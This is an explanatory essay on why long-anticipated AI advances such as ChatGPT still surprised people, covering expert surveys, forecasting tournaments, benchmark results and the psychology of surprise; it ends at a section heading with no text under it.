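# Why AI progress that was long anticipated still surprises people

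## What it means for an anticipated advance to be a surprise

For decades, researchers, forecasters, novelists and journalists have described machines that converse, translate or write prose, and some have predicted when such machines would appear. When one appears, much of the public and some experts are astonished. Whether their astonishment is reasonable depends on what people had forecast, for when, and how confidently. It also depends on what we mean by "anticipated" and "surprise", which can each mean several things.

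ChatGPT shows the difficulty. OpenAI released this chatbot in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on a large amount of it. According to *Scale schlep and systems*, a post by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper on the blog Planned Obsolescence, such models were still a niche scientific interest in January 2022. By February 2023, ChatGPT had 100 million users.

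In June 2023 the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander joked in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nobody had predicted the AI revolution "except for the 352 experts who were asked to predict it". He meant the AI researchers who answered a survey by Katja Grace in 2016. They had given AI an even chance of writing essays for a high-school history class by 2023, the year Alexander says it managed to do so. Two months later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, Cotra and Piper concluded that language models really had taken the world by surprise, as the press coverage implied, and that this included experts. Forecasters in contests held in 2021 and 2022 had underestimated the models, as had respondents to a repeat of Grace's survey in the summer of 2022.

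The two essays largely agree on the facts, despite their openings. Alexander also describes the 2022 survey, and says he would be in awe of the 2016 panel if not for that second round. The essays seem to contradict each other mostly because of the word "anticipated".

### Four meanings of "anticipated"

An advance is anticipated in the weakest sense if it is *imaginable*, meaning that somebody has described it. The description can come from a novel or a survey question. Anyone who read Grace's list in 2016 had thought, at least briefly, about a machine writing a history essay. But people can imagine an advance without committing to a probability. Alexander describes a popular view around 2020 that AI able to match humans at everything would never come or might take centuries, though people who held this view could easily picture such AI.

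An advance can also be *expected some day*. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Planned Obsolescence quotes, had felt that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years off, and said in 2023 that the pace of progress had "completely caught me off guard". There is no inconsistency in that. Cotra's own work offers a subtler example. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a human, and when somebody would be able to afford it; her middle estimate was about 2052. Looking back in 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also by Alexander, credits her with the right driver of progress, growth in computing power, and judges her date about twenty years too late. Most of the error lay in one input. Her model had algorithms improving by roughly 30% a year, and later measurements put the figure nearer 200%. (The verdict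 "twenty years too late" rests on newer forecasts, since human-level AI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so it could itself turn out wrong.)

*Expected by a date* is more demanding, and even people who expect fast progress fail at it. On 14 January 2026 Cotra published a forecast of the longest software task, measured in the hours a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete about half the time by the end of the year. The best model at the time could manage about five hours. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she no longer found her forecast plausible and now guessed more than 100 hours. The forecast had not yet been proven wrong, since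 the measurement was very uncertain (the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours) and the year had ten months to go, but she had changed her mind within weeks of publishing it.

Finally, an advance can be *prepared for*, which depends less on what people believe than on what they have done about it. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a statement by a member of OpenAI's agent-security staff about incidents involving the company's own AI agents. The staff member called it an understatement to say that the suddenness of the models' new abilities had surprised the staff, and added that "security posture takes time to develop". The staff member also asked whether other organisations had the people and procedures to cope with a sudden jump. An organisation can have a good forecast and still lack them.

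Once these senses are separated, both essays can be right. Alexander's joke is true of the 2016 panel, which correctly predicted the date by which AI would write the history essay. Cotra's "yes" is true of the researchers of 2022, who expected the essay in 2025 when ChatGPT was only months away.

### How to read a forecast

The history essay is a *milestone*, a described task that AI either can or cannot yet do. Somebody has to judge whether a machine has met the description, and Alexander admits that this is hard and subjective. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of graded problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. One called MATH, for instance, consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Benchmark results leave less room for argument than milestones, but they are often further from what people care about.

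A *median forecast* is the middle answer of a group. When the question asks for a date, each answer is usually the year by which the respondent thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median of 2023 is much weaker than the statement "it will happen in 2023", because it leaves half the probability to later years. The median also doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. An arrival in 2019 is unremarkable if the same people saw a 10% chance by 2018, but a shock if they saw a 10% chance only by 2022. Grace's survey asked for the 10% and 90% years as well as the middle one partly for this reason. Judging a surprise by the median alone ignores the spread, which is the part of the forecast that matters most.

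Forecasts are *calibrated* when events happen as often as the stated chances imply: about seven in ten of the things a forecaster calls 70% likely come about. No single event can establish this. Someone who gave an advance a one in ten chance and then saw it happen may be perfectly calibrated, since one in ten such events should happen. A run of errors in the same direction is evidence of poor calibration. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay on software engineering ("SWE") from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes such a run. Two new models performed well above the author's expectations, but the author did not make much of that alone, since some models are bound to be large jumps. The next model was also above expectations, even after the author had adjusted them for the earlier two.

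A *superforecaster* is a person with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Superforecasters do not have to be experts in the subject they forecast, and a good record on elections and wars may not carry over to AI.

### Stated probability, felt surprise and expressed surprise

Suppose a woman says at breakfast that there is a one in ten chance of a clear road to work. That is her *stated probability*, the chance she put on record before the event. The road turns out to be empty. She may feel a small jolt as she pulls onto it, which is *felt surprise*, or she may be thinking about a meeting and feel nothing. At the coffee machine she tells a colleague that she was surprised there was no traffic, which is *expressed surprise*. *What Makes Something Surprising?*, by the philosophers Baras and Na'aman, is the source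 of the coffee-machine remark, and it points out that the colleague would probably take the remark to mean only that the speaker had expected traffic, not that she had felt an emotion.

How surprised people feel matches the probability they gave an event fairly closely when both are measured at the time. *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) reviews an experiment in which people answered quiz questions, rated how certain they were, and then saw the solutions. Within each person, the strength of surprise rose with the unexpectedness of the solution, with an average correlation of .78, where 1 would be a perfect match. The simplest model in the review makes surprise proportional to 1 − P(A), where P(A) is the probability the person gave event A, so the clear road scores 0.9.

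That works well where there are two possible outcomes. Where there are many it fails, because every ticket in a lottery has a tiny chance of winning and yet the winning number startles nobody. Another model therefore compares the event with M, the outcome that had seemed most likely:

S(A) = log₂(1 + P(M) − P(A))

In a fair lottery P(M) and P(A) are equal, so the formula gives log₂ 1 = 0. AI advances are like lottery draws in that a milestone was always unlikely to fall in any particular month, and that alone is no reason for amazement.

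Facial expression is a much poorer guide to whether someone feels surprised. In the experiments that Reisenzein and colleagues review, only about 10 to 30% of surprised people showed even part of the classic expression, usually raised eyebrows, though Schuetzwohl and Reisenzein report that participants believed they had shown a strong one. Press coverage, by contrast, can overstate surprise. The press called ChatGPT "breathtaking" and "dazzling", but these words express admiration at least as much as disbelief, and people also use them for things they expected.

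A person can be surprised without having made a forecast. According to Reisenzein and colleagues, when an event occurs, the mind can use background knowledge to work out an expectation that the event contradicts. Many early users of ChatGPT, who had never thought about language models, must have been surprised in this way. Their surprise shows that the chatbot clashed with their idea of computers, but not that they had earlier judged it improbable, still less that it was improbable. *When Success Is Surprising*, a study of how children interpret other people's surprise, cautions in a note that a surprised reaction is, strictly, informative about the person's prior beliefs and not about the truth.

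### When surprise is warranted

Baras and Na'aman separate what causes surprise from what merits it. On their account, an event merits surprise only if the person did not expect it, had no good reason to expect it, and finds it significant in some way. To illustrate the second condition, they describe coming home on your birthday, seeing your friends' bicycles parked outside your building, not realizing that your friends are waiting inside, and jumping when they shout. You are surprised, but the event doesn't merit surprise because the bicycles gave you good reason to expect it.

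Whether an AI advance warrants surprise depends on what evidence a person had already come across, so the same advance can warrant it in some people and not in others. Alexander did not expect AI to write history essays by 2023, and he doubts that most journalists, technology executives or history teachers did. Grace's results were available, but it seems a lot to expect a history teacher to have read them. A researcher who worked on language models and followed the published results had less reason to be surprised.

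The condition of significance also allows some surprise when the odds were even. Baras and Na'aman imagine someone who buys half the tickets in a high-stakes lottery and wins. They think she should not be very surprised, but that a little surprise is fitting because the stakes were so high. An advance that arrives at its median forecast date is much like this win. People may reasonably be somewhat surprised by it even though the forecast was sound.

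### The order of judgement

This suggests starting with what people wrote down before the event, and keeping AI researchers, tournament forecasters and the general public separate, because one group may have foreseen an advance that surprised another. The next step is to compute from those forecasts how unlikely it was that the advance would come as early as it did. This has to come before any psychological explanation, because if well-informed people gave the event one chance in fifty, their surprise needs no further explanation, but if they gave it one in two, it does.

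*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think that it was more foreseeable than it was. Old forecasts are therefore better evidence of surprise than recollections, including those of experts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a United States Senate committee in 2023 that ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. His testimony is more credible because hindsight bias tends to make people understate their surprise, but he gave it after the event and didn't quantify how surprised he was.

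Several things could explain any surprise that the probabilities don't account for. One is *availability*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Others are the false alarms of earlier decades and the calm of other people. Each explanation needs testing, because any of them can be made to sound plausible after the fact. The last step is to compare the forecasters' wording of the milestone with how people described it when it arrived. If the description changed, the forecast and the reaction may concern different things.

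Surprise at an advance was warranted if people with access to the relevant evidence had forecast a low chance of it arriving that early, and if it really met the description they had been given. Repeated misses in the same direction strengthen the case, because they suggest that the forecasts were wrong rather than unlucky. Surprise was unwarranted if the forecasts had given the advance a substantial chance by that date and the surprised person knew of them, or should have, but still reacted as if it had been nearly impossible. An example would be a researcher who in 2016 gave even odds on machine-written history essays by 2023 and was dumbfounded when they came. The same reaction would be understandable in a teacher who had no reason to know of such forecasts and first came across one of these essays in a pile of homework.

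## Finding what AI researchers had forecast

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is one of the fullest records of what AI researchers expected, and when. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led it four times, in 2016 (the round that Alexander joked about), 2022, 2023 and 2024. The answers are public but easy to misread, because they depend heavily on how the team asked the questions.

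### How the surveys work

Grace and her colleagues email researchers who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 they used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since then they have used six venues. About 21% of those they contacted replied in 2016 and 17% in 2022. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace gives the 2023 rate as 15%, which she considers ordinary for a survey of about 20,000 scientists.

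A low response rate matters if the people who answer differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. To limit this kind of bias, Grace pays respondents (about $50 each in 2023) and keeps the invitation vague. In 2023 she also looked up details of people who had not replied, and found that researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to respond. Those who did respond expected human-level AI sooner, so their underrepresentation should make the survey's dates too late, if anything.

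Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), their paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, that the respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill.

In the 2016 survey, each of the 352 respondents received four milestones at random from a list of 32, so only about 44 people considered any one milestone. The team also split the respondents in half and asked each half the question in a different form. The famous forecast for the history essay therefore comes from roughly 22 people.

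Half of the respondents got a *fixed-probability* question, which asked how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half got a *fixed-year* question, which asked how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, so they should agree, but the medians for the essay in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) are far apart. The fixed-probability group gave a 50% chance within seven years, by 2023. The fixed-year group gave a 25% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within twenty, by 2036.

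Alexander used the fixed-probability answers. If he had used the fixed-year answers, he would have had to report that experts thought machine-written history essays were fairly unlikely before 2026. The group that said 2023 spread its probability widely, from a 10% chance by 2018 to a 90% chance by 2031.

Grace and colleagues found that fixed-year questions also produced systematically later dates in 2022 and 2023. In an analysis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Levermore (2023) found the effect less uniform in the 2016 forecasts. Of the ten milestones he sampled, the fixed-year question gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. The earlier of the two dates forecast for the essay was more accurate, but one milestone can't show which form of question people answer better.

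The exact wording of a milestone matters too. The survey defines a task as *feasible* if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, do it in less than a year. So a task that somebody completes in early 2023 was already feasible in 2022, and a task can be feasible for years without anyone attempting it. Later summaries sometimes change the milestones' descriptions. Alexander's table describes the laundry milestone as folding "as well as the best humans", but the survey's standard was the median employee of a clothing store. The history essay had to earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors, but most retellings leave out the second condition.

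### What the 2016 panel got right

Alexander compared the median forecasts from 2016 with what had happened by June 2023. He counted six milestones for which the panel's dates were too early and six for which they were too late, and concluded that the panel had no consistent bias. His table seems to show eight for which the dates were too early. AI reached three of these up to a year after the median date, and the other five were overdue (phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes). The difference doesn't much affect his conclusion.

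A count of early and late arrivals ignores how confident the forecasters were. Levermore took confidence into account by using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability p that a forecaster gave each event and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore graded the milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He subtracted a year because of the definition of feasibility, so he needed the experts' estimate of the chance that a machine would do each task within 5.5 years. They had given poker 90%, and a machine had succeeded, so that forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. He counted their forecast for Angry Birds as 50%, and no machine had succeeded, so it scores 0.25. The large errors,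 which score 0.81 each, were on tasks that he counted at 10% and that machines had mastered, such as transcribing accented speech as well as a person. The average over all 32 milestones was 0.21.

Levermore then tested whether earlier or later dates would have improved the experts' score. Making every waiting time 1.5 times longer worsened it to about 0.27, and shortening the times by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 also made it worse, to 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for earlier ones. So the panel had judged the overall pace well. By Levermore's grading, AI had reached ten of the 32 milestones, and he estimated that the experts' probabilities implied about nine.

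The panel was less good at telling which ones. On the same grading, a forecaster who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave all 32 the same 30% chance would have scored practically the same as the experts. (The comparison is a little hard on them, because Levermore rounded their probabilities down. A task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10% at 5.5 years.)

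Levermore writes that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the experts predicted, and game playing and robotics more slowly. He counted six tasks at 10% that AI had mastered, all involving language, code or video: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions that have no settled answer, explaining a machine's moves in a computer game, and recreating a filmed scene from a new angle. Of the seven tasks at 50%, AI had mastered three but not StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari games or laundry.

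Someone on the 2016 panel could have been right about the general pace of AI and still have had good reason to be surprised by ChatGPT in 2022, because so much of the progress had come in language.

### What went wrong in 2022

The team asked a new panel about the same milestones between 12 June and 3 August 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 researchers responded. By Alexander's count in June 2023, nine milestones had already been reached earlier than the new median forecasts, and none had been reached later.

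We learn very little from the fact that none came later, because the earliest median date on the new list was 2024 (for Angry Birds, again), so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. We learn more from how early the nine were. The respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being achieved by the time they were. The respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which tasks would be achieved. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted order and the real one at 0.1 to 0.2.

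Three of the nine milestones had been reached before the 2022 survey began. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. The 2016 panel's median forecast for poker had been 2019, but the 2022 panel's was 2027, eight years after the event. The 2022 panel also gave 2025 for grouping images of unfamiliar objects and for writing simple Python programs, though Alexander judged that machines had done both in 2021. Grace knew that some of the milestones were out of date but kept them so that the two surveys would match.

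It may be unfair to blame the respondents for these answers. A question that begins "how many years until" implies that nobody has done the task yet, and respondents who were asked about poker were usually also asked about tasks that nobody had done. A few people did answer zero. Others may have assumed they had misunderstood the question, and some had probably never heard of Pluribus, since someone who works on computer vision has no particular reason to follow poker.

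Alexander answers this objection fairly well with five other milestones. His judges ruled that ChatGPT met them when it came out, less than four months after the survey closed. No machine had publicly done these tasks when the respondents answered, so they had no reason to suspect a trick, yet they predicted that the tasks were four, five, five, nine and ten years away. By the survey's definition, the tasks were already feasible when they answered, since a laboratory managed them well within a year.

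The grading is a bigger problem. Judging by the dates in Alexander's table, the five milestones were sorting long lists, answering factoid questions, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions with no settled answer, and explaining a machine's moves in a computer game. For the factoid and open-ended questions, the survey required the machine to find its answers on the internet and to do better than an expert with internet access. ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out. It probably also could not explain the moves of any game-playing machine concisely and completely, as that milestone requires.

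Graders also disagree with one another, and sometimes grade the same milestone inconsistently. Levermore marked the history essay as not yet met in February 2023, while Alexander marked it as met that year. Alexander's table for the 2016 forecasts counts speech transcription and the video task as achieved, but his table for the 2022 forecasts does not. These decisions can change how accurate the forecasts appear. If Levermore had counted the essay as met, the 2016 panel's Brier score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.24, because his rounding put the experts' forecast at only a 10% chance.

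Stricter grading would make the 2022 panel's forecasts look more accurate and the 2016 panel's less so. Without the three most doubtful ChatGPT milestones, Levermore's total falls from ten to seven, against about nine expected, which makes the 2016 panel look slightly too optimistic about AI. The 2022 panel's forecasts would still look too late. Its median for good answers to questions with no settled answer was 2032, and poker and Python remain on the list. Forecasters in the benchmark contests of the time also underestimated progress. It seems safe to say that the researchers of 2022 underestimated language models, though it is less clear by how many years.

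### Dates that recede

The two panels came from the same conferences and answered the same questions, and 45 people took part in both. It is odd that one did so much better than the other.

Alexander's explanation starts with Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years after the date of the forecast. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible task, without having a particular date in mind. If six years sounds right, they will say 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI first does the task in 2023, the 2016 respondents will look prescient and the 2022 respondents will look foolish, although both groups reasoned the same way.

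He tested this by checking how far each median moved between the surveys. Respondents with a firm date in mind would have repeated it, and respondents with only a distance in mind would have moved it by six years. The median slip was three years, halfway between the two. (The mean was only about one year, because the dates for three very hard tasks came 14 to 29 years closer: proving publishable theorems, winning the Putnam mathematics competition and writing a best-selling novel.)

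Forecasters can have good reason to move a date later. Someone who had expected a machine to beat the best StarCraft players by 2020, and saw in 2022 that none had met the survey's conditions, was right to choose a later year. But this applies only to tasks that are still undone, so it can't explain why the date for poker moved later by eight years even though a machine had already mastered the game.

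If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel's success with language was partly luck, and we should hesitate to cite it as proof that experts foresaw ChatGPT. His test is only suggestive, because a three-year slip could also occur if only some respondents had real models of progress.

### One panel, two dates for human-level AI

The most quoted figure from these surveys is the date for *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the forecast was an even chance of HLMI by 2061. The team also asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Alexander gives the result as 2138, while Grace and colleagues give it as 2136.

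These dates are very hard to reconcile. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation of occupations should not come about 75 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, though they point out differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question on occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of an especially difficult job may have made full automation seem further off, but this is a guess.

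The gap has persisted in every round:

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of automating all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 after exclusions | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for the automation of all occupations moved 28 years later. A writer could therefore have used the same surveys to argue that researchers had become slightly more optimistic about AI or much less optimistic.

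By October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, researchers expected HLMI 13 years sooner than before and the automation of occupations 48 years sooner. Grace and colleagues had widened the pool from two venues to six, but they found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the others. The jump is evidence of surprise, since researchers who had fully expected that year's advances would have had little reason to revise their dates so far. Oddly, forecasts for the 32 near-term milestones moved much less. They came one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved further away.

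The figures for 2024 come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio about the fourth round of the survey. AI Impacts carried out this round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, so the answers were already 21 months old when they appeared. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because it draws the sample from publication venues where those companies publish less and less. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether experts foresaw a particular product, since the people who build a product are the most likely to have foreseen it.

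The 2047 figure depends on how the team combined the answers. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. Other reasonable methods give different years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the 2023 survey's answers about tasks with those about occupations, took the median of the curves instead of the mean, and arrived at 2073.

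He recommends against reducing the results to a single year. In his analysis, the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The experts also disagreed widely, with the middle half putting the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Part of that range comes from differences in how the question was asked, so some of it may reflect unstable opinions rather than real disagreement.

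Adamczewski also looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or for the automation of all occupations. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, and the seventh gave both. People who know the survey secondhand will therefore mostly have heard the earlier date, and may believe that experts expect human-level AI sooner, and with more agreement, than their answers as a whole suggest.

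### Checking a claim that "experts expected this"

Suppose that a song by an AI system enters the US Top 40 late in 2026, and a newspaper reports that experts had predicted it for that year. The claim would have some basis, because in 2016 the fixed-probability group gave even odds that such a song would chart within ten years.

Before repeating the claim, a reader should check what the rest of the panel said, whether later forecasters agreed, and how wide a range of years the forecast covered. AI Impacts gives the fixed-year group's median as a 27.5% chance within ten years. The 2022 panel gave a later median, 2029. The people who gave 2026 as their middle year put the chance at 10% by 2021 and 90% only by 2036, so the newspaper could have called them right if the song had come in almost any year between. There were only about 22 of them, all of whom had written machine-learning papers,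 and they may have known little about what makes a hit.

The milestone's description required the system to output the complete song as an audio file, so a hit with a human singer would not count. The forecast was also about when such a song would become feasible. If a laboratory could have made one in 2024 but didn't, the milestone was met then, and the chart entry two years later is only when the public noticed.

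The newspaper could fairly write that researchers in 2016 put the chance of such a song by 2026 at between a quarter and a half, depending on how they were asked, and that researchers in 2022 expected it to take a few years longer.

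## Finding what tournament forecasters had predicted

Grace paid her respondents in 2023 whether or not their dates turned out to be right, but forecasting contests reward accuracy. The organisers ask about something they can check on a fixed day, such as the best score any AI system will have reached on a benchmark by 30 June 2022, then grade every answer.

Contestants usually spread their probability over the whole range of possible results, so the organisers can see where the actual result falls in each forecast. If it falls at a forecaster's 41st percentile, she had put a 41% chance on a lower result and 59% on a higher one, so she has no reason to be surprised. She had nearly ruled out a result as high as her 99th percentile.

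Rewards for accuracy only work if honesty pays best. Contests therefore use *proper scoring rules*, of which the Brier score is one. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The penalty she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero when p = q. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects a penalty of 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90% or hedges to 50%, she expects 0.25.

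Forecasting tournaments have a good record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts how the American intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored one from 2011 to 2015, and how keeping score let its organisers identify people and methods that did much better than the baselines. But the questions have to be narrow, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), a paper on human and machine judgement, objects that they lack the messiness of real problems. A forecast of ChatGPT's score on a mathematics benchmark, for example, would not have covered what people found dazzling about it.

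### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Contestants forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). One benchmark was MATH, and another was MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested computer vision, one on recognising actions in videos and the other on recognising images altered to fool the system.

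The forecasters expected scores on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but they reached 50.3%. They expected scores on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but they reached about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of their forecasts. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered it extremely unlikely that any model would pass even 20% on MATH. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, but resistance to doctored images improved more slowly.

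The size of the forecasting error on MATH depended heavily on timing. The record came from a paper on Google's Minerva model, which appeared on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. (Steinhardt wrote that it appeared on the day of the deadline.) The best published score before then was about 7%. If the paper had come out two days later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high.

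The timing only partly excuses the forecasters. They had expected scores on MATH to reach about 52% in 2025, three years after Minerva nearly reached that level. By 1 January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, the figure used to resolve Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus.

Steinhardt had expected even less. The forecast of 52% for 2025 astonished him when he first saw it, and he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. He believed most of his colleagues were even more sceptical. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what machine learning could do.

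Hypermind's software may have made the forecasters look worse than they were, because on some questions it limited how widely they could spread their probability. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, commented under Steinhardt's post that a wider spread would have had a 40% chance of putting the MMLU result within his forecast range, but that the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026. Samotsvety had no such limit and gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50% by then.

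It's harder to say whether better forecasters would have predicted the jump. Another commenter argued that few people had tried to build a system for MATH, so low scores were weak evidence that the problems would stay hard. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted to writing with hindsight.

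Steinhardt then published his own forecasts in July 2022 for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result, 86.4% from OpenAI's GPT-4, fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were close on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly noted that combining two existing methods should give about 74%.

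*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd the best calibrated of these forecasters. Two questions are too few to establish that, and Steinhardt himself warns about the small number.

He also revised his impression that his colleagues did worse than professional forecasters, which had come from hallway conversations. When AI experts wrote down numbers, with a small reward for being right, they seemed to do better than the generalist forecasters. At least one contestant commented that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

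### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most of those AI experts had taken part in a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who forecast on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved others' forecasts. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

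By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading contest for high-school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
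|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the IMO in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had little reason to be astonished by the first three results. The superforecasters had more, and they had given the IMO gold only a 1 in 43 chance. Both groups underestimated all four results, which counts against them, but less than four separate errors would. Better language models raised all of these scores together, so anyone who underestimated the models was bound to miss several times.

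How surprising the gold medal was also depended on which forecast a person had read. Traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* at one point put the chance of a gold by the end of 2025 at 45%. Someone who had seen that figure had far less reason to be amazed in July 2025 than someone who knew only the superforecasters' number from 2022.

The superforecasters seem to have been slow to respond to news. In the first stage they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, even though Minerva, released at about the time those forecasts were due, had already reached 50%. Steinhardt, who found this in the tournament's data, adds that they later raised the forecast. One participant cited the Hypermind results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the group still didn't raise its forecasts far enough.

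Both groups also expected spending on AI to grow slowly, which would naturally lead them to expect less progress. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their estimates with those of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimated that spending on training would grow by 34 to 91% a year, while the superforecasters estimated 6 to 11% and the experts about 6 to 20%. Participants argued that training costs had been stable for years and that large companies were cutting back. Both groups thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost $100 million to $180 million, whereas Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence in 2023, expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025.

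Forecasters in the same tournament erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

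In both fields the experts expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They were not necessarily the same experts, but given this pattern, the AI experts may have done better partly because of enthusiasm that happened to be justified, not just because of their knowledge of AI.

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving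 quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success across all the questions therefore doesn't mean that extrapolating a trend would have predicted the IMO gold.

### Whether forecasters always underestimate AI

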